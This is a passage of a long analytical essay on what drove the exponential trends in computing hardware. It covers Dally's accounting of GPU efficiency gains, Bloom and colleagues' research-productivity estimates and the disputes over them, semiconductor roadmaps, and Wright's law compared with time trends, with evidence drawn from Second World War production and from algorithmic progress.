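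Complex instructions reduce the overhead per operation. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules. On older GPUs, the instruction then performed one multiplication and one addition, which used 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy was overhead. A newer instruction multiplies small grids of numbers, performing 128 operations for 110 picojoules on top of the same overhead. This cuts the energy per operation about 14-fold, fairly close to the 12.5-fold that Dally claims. But in 2026 he put the remaining overhead at about 11%, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by only about an eighth.

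Sparsity works because many of the numbers in a trained AI model are close to zero. Engineers set two out of every four to exactly zero so the chip can skip them, then retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy. Further gains require setting a larger share to zero, which eventually makes the model less accurate.

Dally credits shrinking, the driver behind Dennard scaling, with a threefold gain in performance per watt over twelve years. He says the spacing of the wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three in that time. The process names went from 28 nanometres to 4, a factor of seven, but he calls such numbers "a little bit made up". Under Dennard scaling, performance per watt would have improved by the cube of the shrink factor, so a threefold shrink would have given a gain of 27 instead of 3.

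All of this is a company's account of its own products, and the chart makes them look better in several ways. The vertical axis is in 8-bit operations, but the 2012 chip was doing 32-bit arithmetic. The figure of 4,000 trillion includes operations that the chip skips; without them it is 2,000 trillion. From 2024, the chart counts two dies as one processor, and Dally later said NVIDIA had "cheated a little bit" by doing this. Performance rose 5,000-fold over twelve years but performance per watt rose only 1,250-fold, so the newest processor uses about four times as much power as the first. The second die accounts for one doubling, and higher power per die accounts for the other. Dally's factors don't include power per die, so they probably overstate how much the techniques achieved.

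These are also peak rates, which real programs rarely reach. Dally's 2023 slides include results from MLPerf, a set of AI benchmarks run by an independent organisation. NVIDIA's H100 trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as the first submissions for its predecessor two and a half years earlier, while the peak rates on the chart differ by a factor of 3.2. Better software accounts for part of the difference, since it sped up even the older chip by a factor of up to 2.5. The benchmarks give no reason to think that useful performance stood still while peak rates rose.

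### How much room is left

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy a computer releases when it erases one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At its most efficient, NVIDIA's test chip uses about 10⁻¹⁴ joules for an operation on 4-bit numbers, more than three million times as much. Each operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still several powers of ten. No known way of building ordinary transistors comes close to the minimum, because the 60-millivolt step limits how far the voltage can be lowered and sending signals along wires still takes energy.

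Size is a tighter limit. To stay on schedule, the 2001 roadmap required memory chips to have an insulating layer equivalent to 0.01 nanometres of silicon dioxide by 2016, far thinner than a single atom. Only a different material or structure could have met that target. The industry's plans for shrinking memory cells have also slowed. In 2001 it planned to reduce the cell's area 71-fold in 15 years, halving it about every two and a half years. In 2017 it planned an 11-fold reduction over 16 years, halving the area about every four and a half years. According to Kyu, the first target without a known solution was 12 years away in 2001 but only four years away in 2017.

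In his 2024 slides, Dally roughly estimated that better number formats, sparsity and data movement would make AI chips about ten times more efficient. Performance per watt had been doubling every 14 months, so a tenfold gain would sustain that pace for less than four years. He expected a further gain of 10 to 100 times from more efficient and specialised AI models, which is progress in software. By 2026 he was describing "diminishing returns" from new manufacturing processes.

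An estimate like this includes only improvements people have already thought of. A similar list from 2012 might well have left out 4-bit arithmetic. But Moore correctly predicted a slowdown from his list of causes in 1975.

### One trend, or a series of different ones?

In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, Merritt reports that Dally expects the thousandfold gain to continue. The trend is popularly named after Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive. On this view, the end of Dennard scaling supports extrapolation, because performance kept rising after the main driver of progress failed, as it had when vacuum tubes replaced relays and transistors replaced tubes. The trend therefore seems not to depend on any one technique.

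The substitutes sped up different kinds of programs. Programs that have to run one step after another gained speed much more slowly after 2004. AI models that tolerate 4-bit numbers sped up, but scientific simulations that need 64-bit numbers gain nothing from the shorter formats. Taken together, the factors in Dally's ten-year list amount to a doubling every year. Without number formats and sparsity, the remaining factors multiply to about 31, which is a doubling every two years. A chart that switches from the speed of step-by-step programs to the speed of low-precision AI models can look like one continuous trend, even though nobody's programs sped up at that rate throughout.

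The gain is real even though the unit changed. If a model gives equally good answers with 8-bit numbers, its users get more for their money. But in 2012 they could not have known that the improvement would come from shorter numbers, and the long record of faster transistors was no evidence that it would. After Dennard scaling ended, chipmakers kept finding some improvement that buyers would pay for. That is a much looser regularity than a fixed doubling time for clock speed or 32-bit arithmetic, so it gives a forecaster less to work with. Forecasters can also keep a prediction about "computing power" going by changing what they measure, whereas a prediction that names the task, the precision and the power budget can fail clearly, as the 20 GHz forecast did.

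How long the substitutions can continue also depends partly on people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* calls human ingenuity a somewhat unpredictable basis for a law. Merritt reports Dally's view that each new processor now requires new inventions, whereas earlier engineers could rely on the physics of shrinking. Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years.

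## How far did growing research and industry coordination hold the trend in place?

The number of components on a chip kept doubling because the industry put more and more people to work on it. Economists disagree about how much research effort grew, but few doubt that it grew a great deal. Chip companies and their suppliers also used Moore's law as a shared timetable. It is much harder to tell whether the timetable made progress faster or steadier, because competition and demand were changing at the same time.

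### Counting the researchers

Bloom and colleagues applied the formula behind Worlds A and B to real chips:

growth in chip density = research productivity × research effort.

The formula is true by definition, since they define research productivity as growth divided by effort. The hard part is measuring growth and effort.

They used a constant growth rate of 35% a year for density, continuously compounded, from 1971 to 2014, which means density doubled every two years. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment around the world, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. They call the result the effective number of researchers, which is the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

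They divided spending by wages because research costs more as an economy gets richer, even if the same number of people do it. The blog Nintil reworked their data for a smaller group, the equipment makers and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. This group's spending rose almost 16-fold between 1995 and 2015 while skilled wages nearly doubled, so the effective number of researchers rose about eightfold.

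For the whole industry, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since they treated the growth rate of density as constant, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. Each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and density would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

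The result depends on whose research counts, as their alternative estimates show.

| Research included | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Only each company's semiconductor share, judged by its patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 15 years |
| The same, with conglomerates and makers of memory and other special chips at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12 years |
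| All research by chip companies, with the same half weights | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9 years |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5 years |

The adjustment for patents matters because companies branched out beyond semiconductors. At Intel, for example, semiconductors fell from 75% of patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The figure for Intel alone is a poor measure of how hard it is to make chips. Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the increase reflects its growth from a small company into a very large one.

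### Disputes over the 18-fold figure

Bloom and colleagues put the rise at more than 18-fold in their published article, down from more than 75-fold in an early abstract quoted on the blog Wit and Wisdom of an Engineer (2017).

In 2021 Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried to show how fragile even the lower, eightfold estimate is. That estimate leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors. They halved it on the assumption that half of semiconductor research now goes into other products, such as solar cells and sensors. They then divided it by four because the best engineers may have left for software, and by two because large old companies may be worse at using ideas. With these adjustments, research productivity would have doubled since 1971.

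The adjustment for talent changes the result most and has the weakest support. It rests on studies of mathematically gifted young Americans, in which the top quarter of the top 1% were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as the bottom quarter. Guzey and colleagues assumed that the typical chip researcher had slipped by half a percentile in talent. Bloom and colleagues had argued that their measure already allows for talent, because less able researchers earn less and so count for less. The critics doubt that pay follows ability so closely. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about 20% more than the average male graduate.

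The last adjustment, for ageing companies, doesn't help with extrapolation. If bureaucracy doubles the number of people needed for the next doubling of density, the industry still has to pay them. Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers per doubling stayed constant, so their argument casts doubt on how much research productivity fell, but not on whether it fell.

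Nintil also began as a sceptic, but could find no plausible selection of companies for which productivity stayed constant. The eightfold rise it found over 20 years implies that productivity fell by about 10% a year, faster than in the main estimate. TSMC's history probably explains some of that steepness. According to Kyu, the company started in 1987 with manufacturing processes two generations old and took ten years to catch up, so its research budget in 1995 did not yet cover the full cost of working at the frontier.

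Another objection is that Bloom and colleagues assume one idea raises density by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, their conclusion reverses. Guzey and colleagues calculate that chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, which would make each researcher some 64,000 times as productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar argument about an earlier version of the Bloom paper, which reported a 25-fold rise in researchers. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first, and the commentary finds it unsurprising that this took more researchers.

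This is a fair criticism of the claim that ideas in general are getting harder to find, but it doesn't affect the forecast. Extending the trend means projecting a percentage growth rate, so the forecast depends on whether constant effort can keep that rate constant. Guzey and colleagues agree that the definition of an idea is irrelevant to that question.

It matters more why productivity fell. One possibility is duplication, with many teams chasing the same result. Another is that each doubling makes the next one harder. Bloom and colleagues suspect that research productivity in semiconductors fell so fast precisely because the industry expanded its research so much and used up the easier improvements sooner. Nintil writes this idea as

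growth = α × density^(−β) × effort,

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly the work gets harder. To match the 35% growth and the 6.8% fall in productivity, β has to be about 0.19.

This changes the forecast for World B, the imaginary industry whose research productivity fell 7% every year regardless of progress. After ten years of constant effort, its doubling time had risen from two years to nearly four. Under Nintil's formula, it rises to about 3.4 years, because research gets harder more slowly when progress slows. We can't tell from the past record which assumption is right, because effort never stopped growing for long enough to test them.

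### The price of a factory

Research spending excludes most of the cost of chip factories, or fabs. Kyu reports that the cost of a new fab doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, and reached $14 billion in 2015. Finer features need cleaner rooms, more precise machines and more steps.

More expensive fabs did not necessarily mean more expensive chips. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998. Over the same period a growing share of the chips worked, so the cost per usable square centimetre stayed roughly constant. But a company can spread the cost of a fab over many chips only if it can sell them. Kyu writes that only companies with annual sales of several billion dollars could afford to invest on this scale every three years.

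Many companies therefore stopped building fabs for the newest chips. TSMC manufactured for many designers at once, so its production lines stayed busy even when one customer's product failed. Separating design from manufacturing let the industry keep paying for new fabs, while fewer and fewer manufacturers remained at the frontier.

Growing demand paid for both the research and the fabs. According to Flamm's figures, semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09% of the American economy in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997. This growth in the industry's share of the economy was one driver of Moore's law, but it has to slow down eventually. At the same pace, chipmaking would become the entire American economy about 70 years after 1997.

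### From observation to schedule

Moore helped build the industry whose trend he described. He was director of research at Fairchild, a leading chipmaker, when he published the trend in 1965, and he later co-founded Intel. The historian Christophe Lécuyer has studied how Moore's law became a target inside both companies. Outside them, the engineer Carver Mead, who is usually credited with naming Moore's law, used Moore's plots in the early 1970s to persuade others that chips would keep growing more complex.

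Like Mack, Flamm thinks Moore's law worked as a self-fulfilling prophecy, at least through the 1980s. He adds that a slower pace might have been more profitable for the companies if they had all kept to it.

Suppose that launching a new memory chip after three years instead of four costs a company an extra $100 million. If its rivals wait four years, launching early brings in only $50 million, because customers have not yet designed products around the new chip. If its rivals launch after three years, launching late costs it $300 million in lost sales. Each company then does best to launch when it expects the others to, so the industry can settle on either pace, depending on which one companies expect. Shared expectations can't make a technically impossible pace possible, however, or lower the cost of keeping up.

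Suppliers have an even stronger reason to coordinate. A new generation of chips needs new machines to print the patterns, new light-sensitive chemicals and new instruments to find defects, among other things. A company that finishes its part a year early has no buyers yet, and it delays everyone else if it finishes a year late. If all the suppliers believe in the same date, each can start its research at the right time, and they can all see which part is most likely to be late.

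By the 1990s, American chipmakers were setting such dates formally. Japan had overtaken the United States in market share in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 American companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of about $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Their trade association produced the first national roadmap in 1992 and new editions in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join an international version. Competitors could hardly have planned together so openly without a 1984 law that partly exempted registered research consortia from antitrust rules.

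Each roadmap covered the next 15 years, or about five generations of chips. Experts set numerical targets and coloured them by how ready the industry was to meet them. White meant that manufacturers already had a solution, yellow that they knew of one, and red that there was no known solution. Engineers called the red area the "red brick wall". Companies paid for their own work on the next two generations, shared research on the following two with universities and government laboratories, and left most of the research on the fifth to those institutions.

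Kyu stresses that the roadmaps were non-binding guides. They left out market demand and did not prescribe who should do the research. The series ended with the 2015 edition, published in 2016, and a new, broader roadmap followed in 2017.

### Did coordination speed up the 1990s?

In the mid-1990s, chipmakers began introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology every two years, after decades of doing so about every three. SEMATECH had made a shorter cycle one of its aims in 1992, the year of the first roadmap, so the change looks like a good test of what coordination can achieve.

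Chipmakers twice moved faster than the industry's roadmap planned, which complicates the case that coordination held the trend in place. In the 1994 roadmap, the industry still planned on three years between generations. Chipmakers then introduced the 250-nanometre generation a year early, and the roadmap's planners adopted a two-year interval for the next generation only afterwards, in the 1997 edition. In the 1999 edition they called for a return to a longer cycle, but manufacturers still moved from 180 to 130 nanometres in two years.

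Flamm thinks it is far from clear that SEMATECH and the roadmap were solely responsible for the faster cycle. Korean companies had become major producers and Taiwanese companies were catching up fast, so American chipmakers had good reason to hurry regardless of the roadmap. Coordination could still have helped, for example by convincing suppliers that the faster cycle was coming. Flamm doubts that anyone can separate the effect of better planning from the effect of announcing new dates. A comparison with an uncoordinated industry might help, but the Japanese set up a similar consortium in the same decade.

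Prices give a rough estimate of how much the faster cycle mattered. Each new DRAM chip held four times as many components as the last on about 1.4 times the area. If the cost of processing a unit of silicon area stays the same, the cost of a component falls to 1.4/4, or 35%, of its previous level. On a three-year cycle, that is a fall of 30% a year, which matches the average fall in DRAM prices from 1974 to 1995. On a two-year cycle, it is a fall of 41% a year.

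DRAM prices fell 64% a year between late 1995 and late 1998, compared with 30% a year earlier. On a logarithmic scale, the shorter cycle accounts for only about a quarter of that acceleration. Flamm attributed the rest to temporary causes such as swings in demand, fiercer competition and shorter product lives, and he expected the annual decline to settle somewhat above 40%.

Prices fell only 12% a year from 1991 to 1995, during a surge in demand for personal computers, which supports this explanation. From 1991 to 1998, they fell about 38% a year on average, close to the rate that the two-year cycle would produce. Much of the apparent acceleration therefore came from prices returning to normal after being unusually high.

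The fall of about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985 is another reason not to give the roadmap too much credit, because the industry had no roadmap then. Flamm suggests that Japanese manufacturers had lowered processing costs, partly through joint research projects that their government helped to fund. If so, coordination sped up progress in that decade, but the coordination was national and aimed at beating foreign competitors.

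### Effort as a thermostat

Coordination might also have made the trend steadier without making it faster. According to the feedback hypothesis, companies add research effort when progress falls behind schedule and reduce it when progress runs ahead. Yudkowsky raised this possibility about Intel in a 2013 footnote and saw no easy way to check it.

If 100 researchers produced 40% growth a year and the next generation of hardware proved unexpectedly difficult, so that each researcher achieved 30% less, growth would drop to 28%. Hiring 43 more researchers would keep growth at 40%, and the difficulty would not be visible in the curve. Similarly, in a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature hardly moves. Someone who plotted fuel use against indoor temperature might conclude that the furnace has no effect on temperature.

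If this is how the industry worked, a smooth curve is poor evidence that the problems were equally hard throughout. It also gives little warning of a slowdown, because a trend that companies maintain through extra effort could stay smooth until they can't increase that effort any further.

Bloom and colleagues set growth at 35% in every year, so their estimates can't show whether companies responded to slow years. Their curve for research productivity is just the inverse of their curve for effort. The 18-fold rise in effort fits the feedback hypothesis, but it also fits a simpler account in which companies spent a fixed share of their growing sales on research, regardless of the schedule.

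Better evidence comes from the roadmaps, which were meant to find the technologies most likely to cause delays and direct more research at them, so the mechanism existed at least on paper. In principle, one could use the red targets as a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on later progress, and check whether research money moved towards them. But the published roadmaps leave out specific funding programmes, and Kyu writes that anyone studying the roadmaps' effect on research spending will have to look elsewhere.

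The dates of new processors weakly suggest that manufacturers caught up after delays. Kyu lists ten generations of processors, from 350 nanometres in 1995 to 14 nanometres in 2015. The gaps between generations range from 16 to 37 months and average 27. Each of the three 34-month gaps came just before a gap of 21 months or less. But errors in the dates would produce the same pattern, because dating a generation too late makes the gap before it look too long and the gap after it too short. Nine gaps are also too few to rule out chance.

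The industry sometimes adjusted the schedule instead of the effort. In its 2011 roadmap, it planned to shrink a DRAM memory cell to 0.0013 square micrometres by 2017. In the 2017 edition, the target for that year was 0.00265, about twice as large. The 2003 edition had already set a target of 0.0025 for 2017, within 6% of the later figure, so planners had become more ambitious after 2003 and then had to retreat. Coordination could hold the trend in place only while research could meet the targets, and for memory cells it no longer could.

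### Was the trend inevitable?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued that the trend was largely inevitable. On this view, the industry would have followed the same path without roadmaps and targets. History gives this idea some support. Nordhaus found that the price of computing was already falling fast in the two decades before Moore's article, when there was no forecast to fulfil. Chipmakers in several countries pursued the same improvements, and they kept to a two-year cycle when the roadmap's planners had called for a slower one.

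Flamm takes the opposite view and sees no technical or physical reason why Moore's law had to hold. He points out that Moore's 1965 forecast did not require smaller components, yet the industry reached similar numbers partly by shrinking them. This can support his view, because nothing prescribed the method, or the opposing view, because abandoning one method did not stop the trend.

It is easier to argue that transistors were bound to shrink than that they were bound to shrink as fast as they did. While Dennard scaling lasted, a smaller transistor was also faster and used less power, so any company that could make one had a strong reason to. With many companies competing, someone would almost certainly have kept shrinking transistors even if Moore had never written his article. That incentive does not explain why the doubling time was two years. The time between new generations fell from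 three years to two within a decade, and by the most conservative estimate that Bloom and colleagues report, keeping density on its trend took at least eight times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the industry would probably still have made denser chips, but much more slowly.

The 1994 roadmap also benefited from what Kyu calls a lucky choice. It considered only one way of building circuits, CMOS, at a time when many engineers still preferred other processes for high-speed and radio circuits. Its planners chose CMOS because it already made up more than 75% of the market. CMOS turned out to shrink further than its rivals and eventually overtook them in performance.

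## Does progress follow the calendar, production or a shared source of innovation?

While chip companies were hiring more researchers, they were also making far more chips. As with Worlds A and B, we cannot tell from the curve alone whether factory experience, research or some steady outside source of new ideas made transistors cheaper. In hardware, these possible causes have rarely departed from their usual growth rates, so economists have looked for evidence in other industries, including wartime aircraft plants.

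### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production in the Second World War, proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Researchers have since found similar patterns in many other products. Wright's law, as it is now known, has the formula

cost = A × Z^(−b),

where Z is cumulative production, A is a constant and b sets the pace. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). A typical value of b is 0.32, which makes each doubling cut the cost by 20%. The 200th aircraft then costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much.

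The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which workers and managers find better methods as they gain experience. But cumulative production can also be a proxy for other things that build up as an industry grows, such as research.

The rival rule is that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however much anyone produces. Economists often call this Moore's law as well, but it concerns cost and applies to any technology, so "time trend" is a less confusing name.

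### Sahal's result

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two rules can produce identical curves. Suppose Wright's law is true and cumulative production doubles every T years, starting from Z₀:

Z = Z₀ × 2^(t/T).

Substituting this into Wright's law gives

cost = A × Z₀^(−b) × 2^(−bt/T).

Everything before the last factor is constant, so the cost falls exponentially with time and halves every T/b years. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every 18 months, the cost falls by about 14% a year, because 0.8^(12/18) ≈ 0.86. Conversely, if costs fall 14% a year for reasons unrelated to production, and production happens to double every 18 months, the data will still fit Wright's law perfectly.

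If annual production stops growing and stays level, costs under the time trend keep falling 14% a year and reach 23% of their starting level after a decade. Under Wright's law, progress slows at once because cumulative production takes longer to double. When growth stops, the cumulative total equals about 2.2 years of current output, so the next doubling takes 2.2 years, the one after it 4.3 years and the third 8.7 years. After a decade, the cost is 57% of its starting level, two and a half times what the time trend predicts.

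### Testing the two rules on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy, computer hardware and beer. They used hindcasts, which are forecasts made from past data only and then scored against what followed. Wright's law did best, but the time trend was close behind. Errors differed about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one formula to another. (Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, later derived a formula for the size of such errors.)

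A third formula linked cost to annual instead of cumulative production, as would be expected if costs fell only because larger factories make each unit more cheaply. Its forecasts were worse over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience contains some extra information. The gap was small, though, and annual production seldom fell much in any of the 62 cases, so the data provide only a weak test.

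Wright's law also had an advantage in these comparisons because its forecasts used the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict first.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the comparison for 51 technologies, usually fitting each formula to six years of data. Wright's law was again only slightly better. The table converts some of their estimates into percentages. The last column shows the fall per doubling that Sahal's result predicts from the two growth rates alone.

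| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Time for cumulative production to double | Measured fall in cost per doubling | Fall predicted by Sahal's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 45% | 14 months | 47% | 49% |
| Transistors | 39% | 14 months | 44% | 45% |
| DRAM | 36% | 13 months | 38% | 39% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 26 months | 23% | 23% |
| Beer | 4% | 57 months | 15% | 16% |

The last two columns agree because both cost and production changed at nearly constant percentage rates. They would agree equally well even if production had no effect on cost.

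Cumulative production is especially hard to tell apart from the calendar because adding up many years smooths out the good and bad ones. If annual production grows at an average logarithmic rate g, and its growth varies from year to year with variance σ², then the growth of cumulative production has a variance of only about

σ² × tanh(g/2).

The second factor is always below one, and for an industry growing 10% a year it is only 0.05. Even in the volatile DRAM business, the yearly growth of cumulative production varied about half as much as the growth of annual production.

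Cases where production did not grow exponentially are the most informative, but Nagy and colleagues had too few of them to tell the rules apart. Lafond and colleagues cite two other studies with conflicting results. Alberth found Wright's law far superior to a time trend, while Magee and others, who measured experience by patents, found that costs fell exponentially even where patenting did not grow exponentially.

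### Cheaper products sell more

The correlation between production and cost may also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by Nordhaus to show how badly this can mislead. In the model, someone who fits Wright's law to the data will estimate the exponent as

(a + b × d) / (a × ε + d).

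Here b is the true effect of experience, a is the yearly fall in cost that would happen without it, d is the yearly growth in demand from causes other than price, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%.

Suppose experience has no effect on costs, so b = 0. Costs fall 10% a year regardless of how much is produced, each 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%, and demand grows another 11% a year. Production then grows 31% a year, and the estimated exponent is 0.10/0.31, or 0.32. That implies costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, which is the textbook result, even though production has no effect on costs here. A government that subsidised production in this industry would not make costs fall any faster.

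### The Second World War as an experiment

To get around this problem, Lafond and colleagues studied American military production in the Second World War. Demand depended mainly on events at the front, and price was not among the three criteria that the War Production Board set in March 1942 for awarding contracts. Production rose steeply and then fell, so it did not grow steadily with time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car fell throughout. This counts against the idea that high monthly output made the cars cheaper, but it fits both Wright's law and a time trend.

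The team assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in cost came from each product's own experience and how much from a time trend common to all products.

| Data | Fall per doubling of experience, ignoring the time trend | Fall per doubling, allowing for the time trend | Share of the decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
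| Unit costs of 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven categories | 12% | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and the time trend mattered about equally. The evidence for an effect of experience is fairly strong in the first two datasets. In the contract prices, the effect disappears when each category has its own time trend, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. The labour data have a different weakness, since a factory that buys better machines needs fewer hours even if nobody has learned anything. They cite a study of wartime cargo ships that attributed most of the gain in labour productivity to machinery.

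The results also depend on how much experience manufacturers had before the war, which the team could only estimate. Changing the estimate often increased the time trend's share, but the share stayed below about 70% for any plausible value.

The time trend does not identify a cause either. In the labour data, it is about 2% a month, which is unlikely to be a permanent rate of progress. It probably includes improvements that reached many plants at once, such as new methods spreading between industries. The study lacked monthly data on research spending for each product, so some of the effect of research may appear in the estimated effect of experience and some in the time trend.

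In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) questions whether demand at individual aircraft plants was independent of cost. The government sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver quickly, so rising productivity could have led to more production. Ilzetzki therefore used changes in demand that came from military strategy. When the armed forces wanted more bombers, for example, every bomber plant faced more demand, however efficient it was. He measured this demand by the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft.

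Each additional 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant. The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants already working close to capacity. Those plants hired subcontractors and worked to reduce absenteeism. More tentative evidence suggests they were also more likely to adopt production lines. Production did lead to improvement here, but largely because managers under pressure looked for better methods, so the same amount of production without that pressure would probably have led to less improvement.

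It is uncertain how far any of this applies to chips, because wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, while chipmakers progress mainly by replacing their designs. Boeing's B-17 bomber, for instance, kept essentially the same design after the first 134 of nearly 7,000 aircraft. Irwin and Klenow's study of DRAM, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases. If most experience is lost with each new generation, factory learning can explain why a particular chip gets cheaper, but it explains much less of a trend that has lasted for dozens of generations.

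### Improvement before the first sale

In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly without any commercial production. They traced the gains to research that created new materials, changed manufacturing processes and made features smaller, three methods that chipmakers have also relied on.

Commercial production is therefore not necessary for progress. It may still matter a great deal later, because companies spend more on research when they expect to sell more. In a chemical company that Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied, costs followed cumulative production most closely for the products that had their own research projects. If chips work the same way, a fall in sales would slow progress after a delay, once companies cut their research, but a short interruption in production that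 left research budgets intact would do little harm.

### Why irregular inventions can add up to a smooth curve

None of these causes explains why the curves are so smooth, given that inventions come at irregular intervals and vary enormously in importance. One possible explanation is the feedback hypothesis, in which companies add effort whenever they fall behind, and other explanations are statistical.

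The simplest explanation for a smooth trend is averaging. For example, a product might have 100 equally expensive parts, each with a one-in-five chance per year of an invention that halves its cost. The cost of a single part would stay flat for years and then suddenly halve. The whole product would get 10% cheaper in an average year, and the fall would be between 8% and 12% in about two years out of three.

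Averaging protects the trend from isolated failures but not from shared ones. If progress on one of the 100 parts stops for good, the yearly fall in the product's cost goes from 10% to 9.9%, too small a change to notice. But as the other parts get cheaper, the stalled part's share of the total cost grows from 1% to about 8% after 20 years and half after 44, when the product is getting cheaper only half as fast. If a common problem halves the chance of an invention for all 100 parts, the yearly fall in cost shrinks to 5% immediately.

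A long trend can also combine successive technologies. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the exponential trends in computing as many overlapping S-curves, one for each technology, that eventually level off. The trend would then break if one technology levelled off before its successor was ready.

A different kind of theory treats invention as a search among designs. In a model by John Muth, an engineer repeatedly tries a new design whose cost is a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the cheapest so far. After t trials the expected cost is

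1 / (1 + t),

which is a tenth after nine trials and a hundredth after 99. A successful trial halves the cost on average, but the chance of success equals the current cost, so successes become rarer as the design improves. If the number of trials rises with production, the result is Wright's law. If engineers make the same number of trials every year, progress keeps slowing down. An exponential trend requires the total number of trials to grow exponentially too.

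McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, extended the search to products with many interacting parts. Each attempt changes one part and the d − 1 others that depend on it, and the engineer accepts the change only if the whole group becomes cheaper. In the long run,

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. When γ = 1 and d = 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. When γ = 1 and d = 3, it cuts the cost by only about 20%, because three new parts have to be cheap together. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run pace.

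If some parts of a product are more entangled than others, the part that is slowest to improve eventually determines the overall rate of progress. When several parts are equally slow, their ups and downs average out and progress is steady. When one part is much slower than the rest, the model predicts that costs will barely move for long periods and then drop sharply. For a product without such a bottleneck, it predicts a gradual slowdown if the number of attempts stops growing exponentially.

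The model is hard to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' findings on chips. Chip density grew about 35% a year, so even in the easy case of γ = 1 and d = 1, attempts would have had to grow about 35% a year. Research effort grew only about 7% a year. Perhaps computer simulation let each engineer try far more designs. Chip engineers also probably weren't searching at random. They could use Dennard's scaling rule to identify changes that would improve a transistor, and a search model doesn't include such a rule. If a rule like this kept the trend going, progress could slow abruptly when the rule stopped working, as growth in clock speeds did in the mid-2000s.

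### Why did algorithms keep pace with hardware?

Algorithms seem to have improved at about the same rate as hardware, which also suggests a shared source of innovation. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson described this as a puzzle, because huge companies develop hardware through closely coordinated research, while algorithms come mostly from small groups of specialists who copy and improve on one another's work. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and the rate of improvement in algorithms seemed to match that well within a factor of two.

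Solving one production-planning problem became 43 million times faster over 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. These factors correspond to logarithmic growth rates of 46% and 71% a year. For large systems of equations, hardware contributed a factor of 10,000 over 25 years and algorithms a factor of a million. In chess and Go programs, hardware and algorithms each contributed roughly half of the progress.

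The rates were similar, but in the first two examples algorithms improved about one and a half times as fast as hardware. The examples may also not be typical, because people who study progress in algorithms tend to look at problems where algorithms have improved, and Hanson's evidence included physics simulations chosen because better software had sped them up.

Progress in hardware and algorithms may have a common cause, such as the digital nature of both or the speed at which researchers share ideas. But many other technologies share these features and have improved much more slowly, so a common cause would have to be something that most other digital technologies lack.

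Hanson found it more plausible that hardware progress drives algorithmic progress. Faster computers let programmers test more ideas. They can also make a known method worth using for the first time. Suppose an old method needs n² steps for a problem of size n and a new one needs 100n. For n = 100 they are equally fast. For n = 10,000 the new method is 100 times as fast, and for n = 1,000,000 it is 10,000 times as fast. As better hardware makes larger problems feasible, the measured benefit of the new method grows even if nobody invents anything further. Algorithms could also drive hardware, since engineers design chips with software, but Hanson noted that this is seldom prominent in accounts of hardware progress.

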